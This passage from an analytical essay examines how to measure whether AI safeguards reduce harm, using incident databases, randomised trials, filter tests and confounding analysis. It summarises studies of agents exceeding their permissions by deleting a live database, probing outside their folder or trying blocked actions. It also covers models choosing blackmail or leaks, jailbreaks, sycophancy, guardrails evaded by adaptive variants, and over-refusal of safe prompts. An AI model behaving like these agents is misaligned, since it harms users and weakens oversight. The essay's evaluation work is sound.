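The third is for publicity, and they apply it only to deepfakes. They include Google searches for "deepfake" in their regression to avoid mistaking increased attention for increased harm. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate was not statistically significant. But incidents also cause searches. Abraham and colleagues mention the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, which drew worldwide attention. Controlling for searches can therefore remove some of the real harm along with the publicity. The same problem arises when controlling for a model's capability if a safeguard has changed that capability.

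California's collision reports provide a rare check on a news-based incident database. The researchers took 75 vehicle incidents from the database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts with official collisions for the years both records covered. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Allowing two months for news to appear raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

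The match is weak partly because the database had only zero to four vehicle incidents a month, and even a random sample that small would follow the official total only loosely. The two records also cover different things. The 75 incidents include a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which belongs in a count of self-driving collisions. Someone who relied on the database would have learned almost nothing about whether California's self-driving cars were crashing more often.

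For the four years from December 2020, the researchers could also compare incidents with mileage. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the database contained 39 vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents a month hardly changed, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents.

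That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a slope this large about 27% of the time. The incidents also came from several states, while the miles came only from California. The mileage figures come from reports on testing, so the denominator also omits any autonomous driving outside the testing programme.

Even the direction of the trend in counts depends on whether incidents are dated by when they happened or when they were reported. When the researchers used the date of occurrence, the expected number rose by 44% about every 37 months. They note that using the date of reporting had shown a decline. Yet in their analysis of deepfakes, they still cite a steep decline for vehicles and credit it to technical improvements and pauses in operation.

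### Seventeen events on the road

Abraham and colleagues next asked whether particular events changed the risk. They chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average monthly risk score, a standardised count of incidents, in the six months before and after. They then corrected for the number of tests, since one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance.

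No event passed the test, and the results were erratic. Of the eight events that the researchers expected to reduce risk, three were followed by lower scores, four by higher scores and one by little change. Of the nine that they expected to increase risk, three were followed by higher scores and four by lower scores.

| Event | Month | Change in average risk score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
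| Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal crash of an Uber test car | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Cruise pauses operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

The researchers consider the lack of significant effects informative. They argue that companies respond to accidents so quickly that the shock and the response cancel out over the following six months. Uber, for instance, suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

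A simpler explanation is that the test could hardly have detected any effect. The database averages about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, or about four in a typical half-year. Suppose a new rule ended incidents completely, so that there were four in the six months before it and none in the six months after. If the rule had no effect, each incident would be equally likely to fall before or after it, so all four would fall before it one time in 16. That probability, about 6%, misses the usual 5% threshold even before any correction for 17 tests. Noise would also produce results that split almost evenly between rises and falls.

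Uber's case cannot support the researchers' explanation either. The crash and the suspension were nine days apart in the same month, so in monthly records they are a single observation, with the same six months before and after and the same change of −0.68. Daily records might separate their effects. Because the mileage figures begin in December 2020, we also do not know whether incidents fell in 2018 because companies drove less or because they drove more safely.

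A quick response to accidents would explain only some of the 17 results. It would not explain the rise after the second federal policy, which was the largest change in the table. The months after that policy include the Waze incident, which a policy on automated vehicles would not have prevented. The fall after the first policy may be partly due to timing, since the policy came four months after the Tesla crash. If attention was unusually high before the policy and then faded, recorded incidents would have fallen even without the policy.

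The best evidence comes from Cruise, because the official reports break down collisions by company. In October 2023 one of its driverless taxis struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company stopped operating. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. A company's response to an accident can therefore cut collisions very quickly, but Cruise's did so by taking its cars off the road, so we can't use the drop to judge whether any safeguard made a mile of driving safer.

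In the AI Incident Database, the same pause appears as a rise of 0.37, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in press coverage. The official reports fell clearly, so the response did more than cancel the shock, and publicity hid its effect in the database. This also casts doubt on their decision not to adjust the vehicle data for media attention, which they justified by arguing that spikes in coverage are brief and do not bias reporting systematically.

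### Deepfakes and the word "mitigated"

The deepfake analysis appears more successful because some of its events pass the significance test. It covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The researchers predict each month's count from the availability of tools, search interest and a smooth trend over time. They define excess risk as the difference between the recorded and predicted counts. Excess risk moved to a higher level in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed there for 43 months.

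Abraham and colleagues then tested 22 laws, company policies and international agreements, using the three months before and after each. Excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and the EU AI Act's entry into force in 2024 had no significant effect. They conclude that measures work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them, but fail when they have to reach anonymous users worldwide.

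The TikTok result is poor evidence for this claim, though the claim may be true, since a platform can delete videos and a declaration cannot. The database had about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month from July 2020 to early 2022, so three months would typically contain one incident or none. The researchers' statistical method for finding lasting shifts also places the start of a low-risk period in July 2020, a month before TikTok acted, and they label that period "COVID-era suppression" in one version of the analysis.

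The same test shows a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019, almost exactly the size of the fall after TikTok's policy. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the challenge may have prompted people to discover new methods. But it is implausible that a competition to detect deepfakes caused such a large rise, and it is hard to see why we should credit TikTok's policy with the fall while explaining away the rise. The researchers acknowledge that their comparisons show only associations in time.

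Their names for the phases of an incident type need similar care, because a policymaker who saw only the word "mitigated" might think that some safeguard had worked. The researchers sort months into phases by the level and trend of risk. Their full six-phase scheme labels deepfakes since March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", but they prefer "endemic and unmitigated" in their main results because nobody has shown that an intervention reduced the risk. A more detailed version labels February to September 2025 "rare and mitigated", even though those months had 13.2 incidents a month, the highest number in the data, because stars for deepfake tools had grown even faster than incidents.

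The researchers also propose a more modest use for incident records. A panel of experts could read the reports and combine them with what they know about the industry. From the vehicle reports, the researchers identified Waymo's early testing in California, Cruise's arrival and withdrawal, and roughly when the amount of driving changed. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. This assumption is reasonable for tracking deployment, but it sets aside much of the question of whether the cars became safer.

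### How the law changes the record

A company that documents the harm its AI has done may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. McGregor thinks this is why companies have not shared incidents as he once hoped. A plaintiff must prove harm to win damages, and their lawyer would ask for any candid internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. According to McGregor, many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and flaws, which contain much of the same information without the word "harm".

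Lawsuits also add to the public record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from the year before, and filings are one of the four series in its incident index. Greater fear of litigation could lead companies to record less internally while public counts rise. A safeguard introduced during such a period would look worse in public records and better in company records.

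Legal protection can encourage people to report incidents. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare reporting systems in several industries. The US voluntary aviation reporting system shields pilots and others from civil liability and some penalties, such as licence suspension, while the AI Incident Database offers no formal protection. But voluntary systems can miss many events even with protections, they find. They recommend compulsory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest, because a broad or vague duty can leave regulators with too many reports of little use.

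A narrow reporting duty, like those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, makes the record more consistent, but only above its threshold. If a safeguard turned severe incidents into mild ones, the official count would fall and leave out much of the remaining harm. Legislators also change the thresholds. California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover new kinds of information, such as biometric identifiers. After such a change, companies can report more breaches even if no more have occurred.

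How regulators handle reports may influence who sends them. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor that receives more reports than it can handle, averaging 25 a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. When the supervisor dealt with the highest-priority risks first, it mitigated severe risks more effectively but tended to neglect the problems that ordinary users reported. In the simulation, neglect discourages people from reporting, so those problems can appear less often in the record without becoming less common. The researchers chose the reporting rates and built the discouragement into the model, so the simulation shows how such a distortion could arise but not how large it is in practice.

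Timing matters most when a government introduces a reporting duty and a safeguard together. Companies start looking for incidents just as the safeguard starts preventing them, and there is no earlier count made the same way to compare with. A government could avoid this by requiring reports a year or two before it requires the safeguard. California's data showed the drop in Cruise's collisions because companies had been filing the same kind of report for years before Cruise stopped operating its cars.

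## Experiments that assign safeguards at random

If a company randomly chooses which half of its accounts get a filter, the two halves differ in use, risk and carefulness only by chance. Those differences shrink as the number of accounts grows.

Random assignment removes both biases in the earlier examples. In the confounding example, adoption followed s = 0.8c + z, and the fitted slope was +0.55 instead of the true effect, −0.4. A lottery replaces that equation with s = z. Safeguards no longer vary with capability, so the slope is −0.4 on average, even if nobody has measured capability. In the reverse causality example, adoption followed s = 0.5y + v. Incidents do not affect a random draw, so the term 0.5y disappears and the slope is again −0.4 on average.

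Even when a company assigns a monitor at random, the monitor can raise the share of incidents that get reported, so the company still has to audit the groups with and without it in the same way.

### What to randomise

Randomising individual requests gives the largest sample. A company could send each request through a filter or past it at random, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again, and the second attempt may miss the filter. Randomising accounts or visitors avoids this. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomised visitors to 100 live shopping and booking sites for 153 days, mostly between competing AI sales agents. Every AI agent ran with the same guardrails, so the experiment can't measure their effect, but it suggests that a similar experiment on a safeguard would be practical.

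A developer that sells AI agents to businesses could randomise which customers get a safeguard. The estimated effect would include risk compensation, since a business that knows it has protection may give its agent riskier work. It would not include the developer's own response, such as releasing a stronger model sooner, because both groups use the same model. If customers can refuse the safeguard, the developer can randomise the offer and use the offer as an instrument for adoption.

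A company can also roll out a safeguard in random order. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,940 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, only a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. Everyone got it the day after the experiment ended. The assistant was not a safeguard, but a company could phase in a filter the same way. The comparison ends once the last group has the filter, though, so a short delay provides little evidence about harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot.

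### When blocked users come back

Researchers who compare randomised groups usually assume that a safeguard applied to one group does not affect the other. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. For example, a user blocked by a filter may open a second account that is assigned to the group without the filter.

Suppose 2,000 fraudsters use a chatbot, and half of them get a filter that stops half of fraudulent attempts. All 1,000 fraudsters without the filter succeed, as do 500 of those with it. Of the 500 who fail, 200 open a second account and try once more. The new accounts are split evenly between the two groups, which adds 100 successes without the filter and 50 with it. The totals are 1,100 and 550, so the filter appears to cut fraud by 50%.

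The company wants to know what would happen if every account had the filter. In that case, 1,000 fraudsters would succeed on their first try, 400 of the others would try again, and 200 of those would succeed. Fraud would fall by 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200.

The company would get the right answer if it could recognise returning fraudsters, perhaps by device or payment card, and put their new accounts in their original group. The filtered group would then have 600 successes (500 plus half of 200), compared with 1,000 in the other group. Randomising whole countries would also keep most second accounts in the right group. Neither solution accounts for fraud that moves to another company's chatbot, because it appears in neither group's figures.

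### How large a trial has to be

Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs an enormous number of sessions. Suppose a chatbot causes 1 incident per 100,000 sessions, and we want to detect a filter that cuts this by 30%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the filter does nothing. With p₁ for the risk without the filter and p₂ for the risk with it, the number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

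n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Here p₁ is 0.00001 and p₂ is 0.000007, so

n = 7.84 × 0.000017 / 0.000003² ≈ 14.8 million

The trial needs about 15 million sessions in each group, or 30 million in all. We would expect 148 incidents without the filter and 104 with it. The required number of sessions falls quickly as the harm becomes more common or the effect gets larger.

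| Risk without the safeguard | 10% cut | 30% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 sessions | 148,000 | 14,700 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 1.5 million | 148,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 149 million | 14.8 million | 4.7 million |

The Taobao workers handled about 2.56 million chats during their experiment. If we tested our filter in a trial of that size, with the chats split evenly, we would expect about 13 incidents in one group and 9 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

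The required sample is usually larger in practice. If people notice only a tenth of incidents, the recorded risk is 1 in a million, and each group needs about 148 million sessions. Randomising businesses instead of sessions also reduces precision, because sessions at the same business tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per business and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10,000 sessions per business, even a correlation of 0.0001 roughly doubles the required sample.

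### The ethics of withholding protection

In the trial with 15 million sessions per group, a filter that works as hoped would leave the unprotected group with about 44 more incidents than the protected one. If each incident were a small fraud that the company could refund, many people would accept the extra incidents in order to learn whether the filter works. The trial would be much harder to defend if each incident were a suicide, and nobody should test a filter against biological weapons by switching it off for half the public.

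A company can often reduce the risk to users in such an experiment by leaving existing safeguards in place, randomising only a new one, and agreeing in advance to stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. If it can't give everyone the safeguard at once, for example because human reviewers are scarce, a lottery leaves nobody worse off on average than any other way of choosing who goes first. It can also randomise only borderline requests, where it doesn't know whether blocking does more good than harm, although the result then applies only to those requests.

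### When a stand-in for harm misleads

Because harm is rare, experimenters usually measure a surrogate outcome, such as the share of bad answers. If 1% of answers are bad, about 15,000 sessions per group are enough to detect a 30% cut. A surrogate is reliable if the safeguard affects harm only through the surrogate, and if the relationship between the surrogate and harm is the same with and without the safeguard. A filter could halve a chatbot's bad answers without reducing harm if everyone it refused got the same answer from another chatbot.

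Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a randomised experiment in which the effect depended on the outcome measured. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their life with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners. One said only that the chatbot was AI, another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the longest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

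The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but they did not significantly change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the labels worked. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

Their data support this less firmly than the title suggests. The longest label lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations and the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. Only the second result was significant, but that does not establish a real difference between the two. The margin of error for the first also extends to a reduction of 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence on willingness to repair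 is stronger, since it rules out an improvement of 0.15 for the longest label. However, willingness is a surrogate for behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised.

Changing the chatbot's answers may work better than labelling them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, that randomly assigned participants to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. The type of answer changed what participants intended to do.

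Surrogates can also exaggerate the harm that a safeguard has to prevent. An essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws lessons from a 2025 trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. At the time, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet for eight weeks. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether they completed all three core tasks. The trial randomised access to AI rather than a safeguard, but someone who estimated a biology filter's value from the test questions alone could have greatly overestimated the harm it would prevent.

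The trial may also have understated what AI could do, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. It cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the faster benchmarks are reliable.

For AI agents, the usual surrogate is the share of actions that follow safety rules, but an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that give agents feedback on the actions they propose. When the researchers inverted the feedback, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100% for safety but completed only 4.7% of its tasks. With feedback from trying out each action in a sandbox, it completed 90% of its tasks but scored 82% for safety, so a company that looked only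 at the safety score would choose the inverted feedback.

In mental health, what users write is an imperfect guide to harm because, as Morrin et al. (2026) note, similar language can reflect very different states of mind. They recommend measuring what happens to people after a conversation, such as changes in certainty or sleep, and linking users' health outcomes to transcripts they agree to donate. A trial could use these measures without waiting for enough suicides or hospital admissions to compare.

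### Tests on live products

A brief search found no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly applied or withheld a safeguard in a live AI product and measured harm. Companies often run randomised tests of product changes, so some may have run such experiments without publishing them. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia state report, reports a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots.

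The closest study we found did not assign its safeguard at random. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to flag worrying answers from ChatGPT and Claude, such as flattery or invented facts. For the first week, the extension checked the conversations of 45 frequent users without showing them the flags. In the second week, the users could see the flags. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the share of answers flagged hardly changed, from 43.2% to 43.9%.

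High-severity flags rose from 2.4% of answers to 3.8%. Everyone started seeing the flags at the same time, so we can't tell whether the rise came from the extension, from different tasks in the second week or from chance. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing the flags to a random half of the users in the second week. The share of flagged answers is also a poor surrogate for incidents here, because the extension doesn't change the chatbot's answers. A user who now checks a doubtful medical claim before acting on it is safer, even if the chatbot makes just as many doubtful claims.

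Other researchers have randomised who uses a live product. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with the companion app Replika while others played word games. This design can show how the chatbot affects people, but not whether any of its safeguards helps.

### Running the same case with and without a safeguard

Outside deployment, researchers can send the same prompt to the same model twice, once with the filter and once without. This lets them observe the counterfactual directly, which no trial on real people can do.

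Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter called Jev with 970 prompts and a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. The simplest version blocked every prompt with an estimated probability of at least 0.5. A tiered version blocked prompts at 0.9 or above, let through those below 0.3, and checked the model's answers to the rest.

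| | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Simple filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Simple filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The filter prevented most answers to harmful prompts but refused many more safe ones. At a higher threshold, the simple filter refused as few safe prompts as the tiered version and answered fewer harmful ones. A study that reported only harmful answers would not show how many safe prompts each version refused.

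The balance would look different in real use, where most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the simple filter with a threshold of 0.5 performs as it did in the test. It would prevent about 708 answers to harmful requests and add about 96,000 wrongful refusals, roughly 135 for each answer prevented. Wrongful refusals would probably be fewer in practice, because the safe test prompts were designed to look dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo. Some answers to harmful prompts are also safe. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe.

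AI agents make different choices from run to run, so researchers have to repeat each case. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents in a simulated environment. One is the 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the replication, the software's tests share a database with the live site, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes real records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database and everything else is the same.

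For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues built 108 replications from 253 reported incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. They report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications (96), but the five models did so in only 57 during the main runs. The other 39 came from older or weaker models, or from changes such as allowing more steps or restoring missing product details.

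After testing the causes of incidents, the researchers tested a safeguard. They took cases in which each model had usually caused harm and added a warning after every tool output, naming the hazard and its consequence. As a placebo, they used a neutral note of the same length. Harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions with the neutral note. With the warning, the rate fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated the relevant rule.

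The comparison is good evidence that the content of the warning mattered. But the researchers already knew what would go wrong, whereas a deployed warning system would have to detect the danger itself. They also selected cases where harm was almost certain, so the size of the reduction does not apply to ordinary work.

They separately tested defences taken from the incident reports and vendors' fixes. No harm occurred in 135 sessions in which the agent had to ask a simulated user for confirmation. That user approved only what the task required, whereas a busy person may approve everything. GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). Checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions, let harm through in under 4% of sessions, but this rose to 28% in variants designed to get around them. The researchers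 wrote such variants for only some of the replications, so the two figures do not cover the same cases. Still, real attackers also adapt to defences, and a fixed set of tests does not account for this.

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) study a system for responding to incidents. After each step, it checks whether the agent has caused harm. If so, it tells the agent how to repair the damage and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The researchers ran an ablation, removing one part of the system to see what it contributed. Without the specific repair instructions, the success rate of repairs fell from 92% to 81% for an agent in a simulated home and from 98% to 77% for one using a web browser.

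The researchers ran the same tasks three times to see whether the new rules prevented repeats. The first round had no rules, and each later round had more rules than the one before.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

No parallel group repeated the tasks without rules, so some of the fall could be variation between runs. Such variation can hardly explain a drop from 54 to 6, but the browser figures are smaller and so less certain. A more serious limitation is that the rules were tested on the same tasks they came from. The coding agent had only nine rules, so each must have covered several tasks, but testing on new tasks would better show whether the rules prevent incidents that nobody has seen before.

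Xiao and colleagues also ran AIR on 85 safe tasks and found that it flagged none as an incident, although its checks made the tasks take 40% to 44% longer. This result does not show how often the newly written rules would block harmless plans. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested another guardrail on a coding agent and found that it prevented harmful behaviour in 129 of 300 runs and had an adverse effect in 32. In most of those 32, the agent failed to finish harmless work, but in seven the guardrail introduced harmful behaviour that had not occurred without it.

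These tests use a fixed set of tasks. Real users rephrase refused requests, give riskier work to agents they trust, or move to another product. The tests therefore estimate a safeguard's effect on a given request, but its effect on incidents also depends on which requests people make once they know about it.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models before and after adding safeguards and publish both results. The first test shows how much harm could follow if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model's weights, and the second shows how safe the model is with the safeguards in place.

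Their test of four models, all now old, shows the problem with publishing only a model's knowledge score or only its compliance rate. They measured knowledge with questions about dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a weapon. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but o1 answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, while Gemini answered about 45%. If their safeguards failed, o1 would probably be more dangerous. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied with half of the requests, so knowledge scores alone would not have distinguished those two models.

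Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge questions as a substitute. A company could do better by running the same requests on its own model with and without safeguards. The difference in results would estimate the safeguards' effect on those requests without confounding by capability. If the company publishes results only for the protected version, readers have to compare them with those of last year's model, which differs in capability as well as safeguards.

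As of July 2025, developers differed in what they reported. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards, Anthropic had reported capabilities using "low-refusal" versions of its models without clearly defining the term, and Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. The definition matters because developers train some safeguards into the model itself. If a "low-refusal" model still refuses some requests, the comparison will understate both the danger without safeguards and how much safeguards reduce it.

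## Comparisons across models, agents and organisations

Without random assignment, researchers can still compare systems that have more safeguards with systems that have fewer. The two groups usually differ in other ways, so researchers control for capability, amount of use and any other recorded characteristics in a regression. The coefficient on safeguards then measures how incidents differ between systems that have different levels of protection but match on all of these characteristics.

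That coefficient equals the safeguard's effect only if no unmeasured cause of incidents also drives adoption. Suppose 40 chatbots have the same benchmark score and number of users, and 20 of them have a filter. Comparing the two groups is fair if the date of a software update determined which chatbots got the filter, but not if developers added it after seeing alarming test results that the analyst doesn't know about.

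The data must also include systems with and without the safeguard at similar levels of capability. If companies following their safety frameworks put a filter on every model above a certain capability level and on none below it, the analyst has no matching pairs. The estimate then depends entirely on guessing how incidents would have grown with capability alone.

### Adjusting for capability

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that safety scores have no stable relationship with capability. They built a capability score from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge, and compared it with safety test results for models released in 2024 and 2025. One safety test measured how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. Another used 50 forbidden requests written as jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to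 get round a model's refusals. They later added newer models, bringing the total to about 40 from 12 organisations.

The figures below are rank correlations between capability and safety. A value of 1 means the more capable model is always safer, and −1 means it is always less safe.

| | 21 models from 2024–25 | Expanded set | Average within organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
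| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.26 |

The changes between the two sets could be due to chance. The averages within organisations also combine very different values. For blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.71 at Anthropic and −1.00 at Mistral, but the Mistral figure comes from only four models, which would fall in exactly the reverse order by chance one time in 24.

Developers train some safeguards into their models, so these correlations combine the danger that capability adds with the protection that developers add in response. A correlation near zero could mean that capability adds no danger, or that safeguards offset the danger it adds.

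Models from different developers still behaved very differently, even when their capability scores were similar. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, compared with 70% for Grok-4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. The study did not measure which safeguards each model had, so these differences cannot be attributed to OpenAI's safeguards, and Wang and colleagues warn that none of their comparisons are causal.

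The most likely hidden confounder is agentic skill, which MMLU and GPQA do not test. Developers with more skilled agents have more reason to adopt safeguards, and those agents can also do more harm. Omitting agentic skill would therefore make safeguards look less effective than they are, much as using an imperfect capability score does.

AgentHarm, one of the other tests, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. Among 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. We can't tell from the safety score alone whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

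Comparisons across models also suffer from small samples. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

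### Comparing agents that share a model

Differences between models matter less if the analyst compares agents built on the same model. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) used a cohort study, a method from epidemiology in which researchers follow a group of people and record their habits and illnesses. The study followed 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600 task runs.

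The agents knew which files each task needed but were not told to leave the others alone. The researchers recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened an unneeded file in its task folder. They recorded "probing" when it went beyond the assignment, for example by searching outside the folder or trying something the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%.

A limit on which files an agent can open would be a safeguard against curiosity, and the study estimates how much probing such a limit might prevent. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing (the chance that it would probe divided by the chance that it wouldn't) were 1.96 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.08 to 3.55. This figure adjusts for the model, the task and the number of commands so far. If curiosity causes the difference, preventing curiosity would prevent about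 25% of probing events (5% to 38%).

The most likely hidden confounder is whether an agent gets stuck. A stuck agent may open spare files for clues and later search outside the folder for the same reason, even if the first action does not lead to the second. This would exaggerate the benefit of limiting access to files. Adjusting for model and task would not remove this bias, because identical agents can fare differently on the same task. In a companion study, when two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

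A limit could also increase recorded probing. The study's definition of probing includes trying something that the environment blocks, so an agent's attempt to open a newly locked file would count.

Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. This is at most weak evidence against a causal link. Even if curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, we would expect that fall to lower probing by only about 2.5 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A better test would remove the spare files for a random half of the agents and count how often each group searches outside its folder.

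### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst who cannot measure a confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain away a result. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a measure of that strength called the E-value.

The method uses risk ratios, which divide the risk in one group by the risk in another. Suppose being stuck is A times as common among curious agents and makes probing B times as likely. The largest risk ratio that it could create by itself is

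A × B / (A + B − 1)

*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) gives a medical example in which formula-fed babies had 3.9 times the risk of dying from respiratory disease as breastfed babies. If smoking quadrupled that risk and were twice as common in families that use formula, it could produce a ratio of at most 8/5, or 1.6, so it could not explain the whole difference.

The E-value is the answer when A and B are equal. Setting both to E and the formula to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which has the solution

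E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Jiang and Colditz report an odds ratio, which exaggerates the risk ratio when an outcome is common. For outcomes that occur in at least 15% of cases, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio as an approximation. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, so the risk ratio is roughly √1.96, or 1.40, and

E = 1.40 + √(1.40 × 0.40) = 2.15

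After accounting for the model, task and command number, being stuck would therefore have to be 2.15 times as common among curious agents and make probing 2.15 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For example, if being stuck were only 1.5 times as common among curious agents, it would have to make probing seven times as likely.

The square root is a rough conversion here. *Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios* (VanderWeele, 2020) shows that it works best when the possible risks are centred on 50%, well above the 18% in this study. The adjustment for command number also suggests that the regression treats each command as a separate chance to probe. If so, 1.96 is closer to a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and the tutorial gives a different conversion for hazard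 ratios.

| How we treat the 1.96 | Approximate risk ratio | E-value | E-value for the lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, common outcome | 1.40 | 2.15 | 1.24 |
| Hazard ratio, common outcome | 1.59 | 2.56 | 1.30 |
| No conversion | 1.96 | 3.33 | 1.37 |

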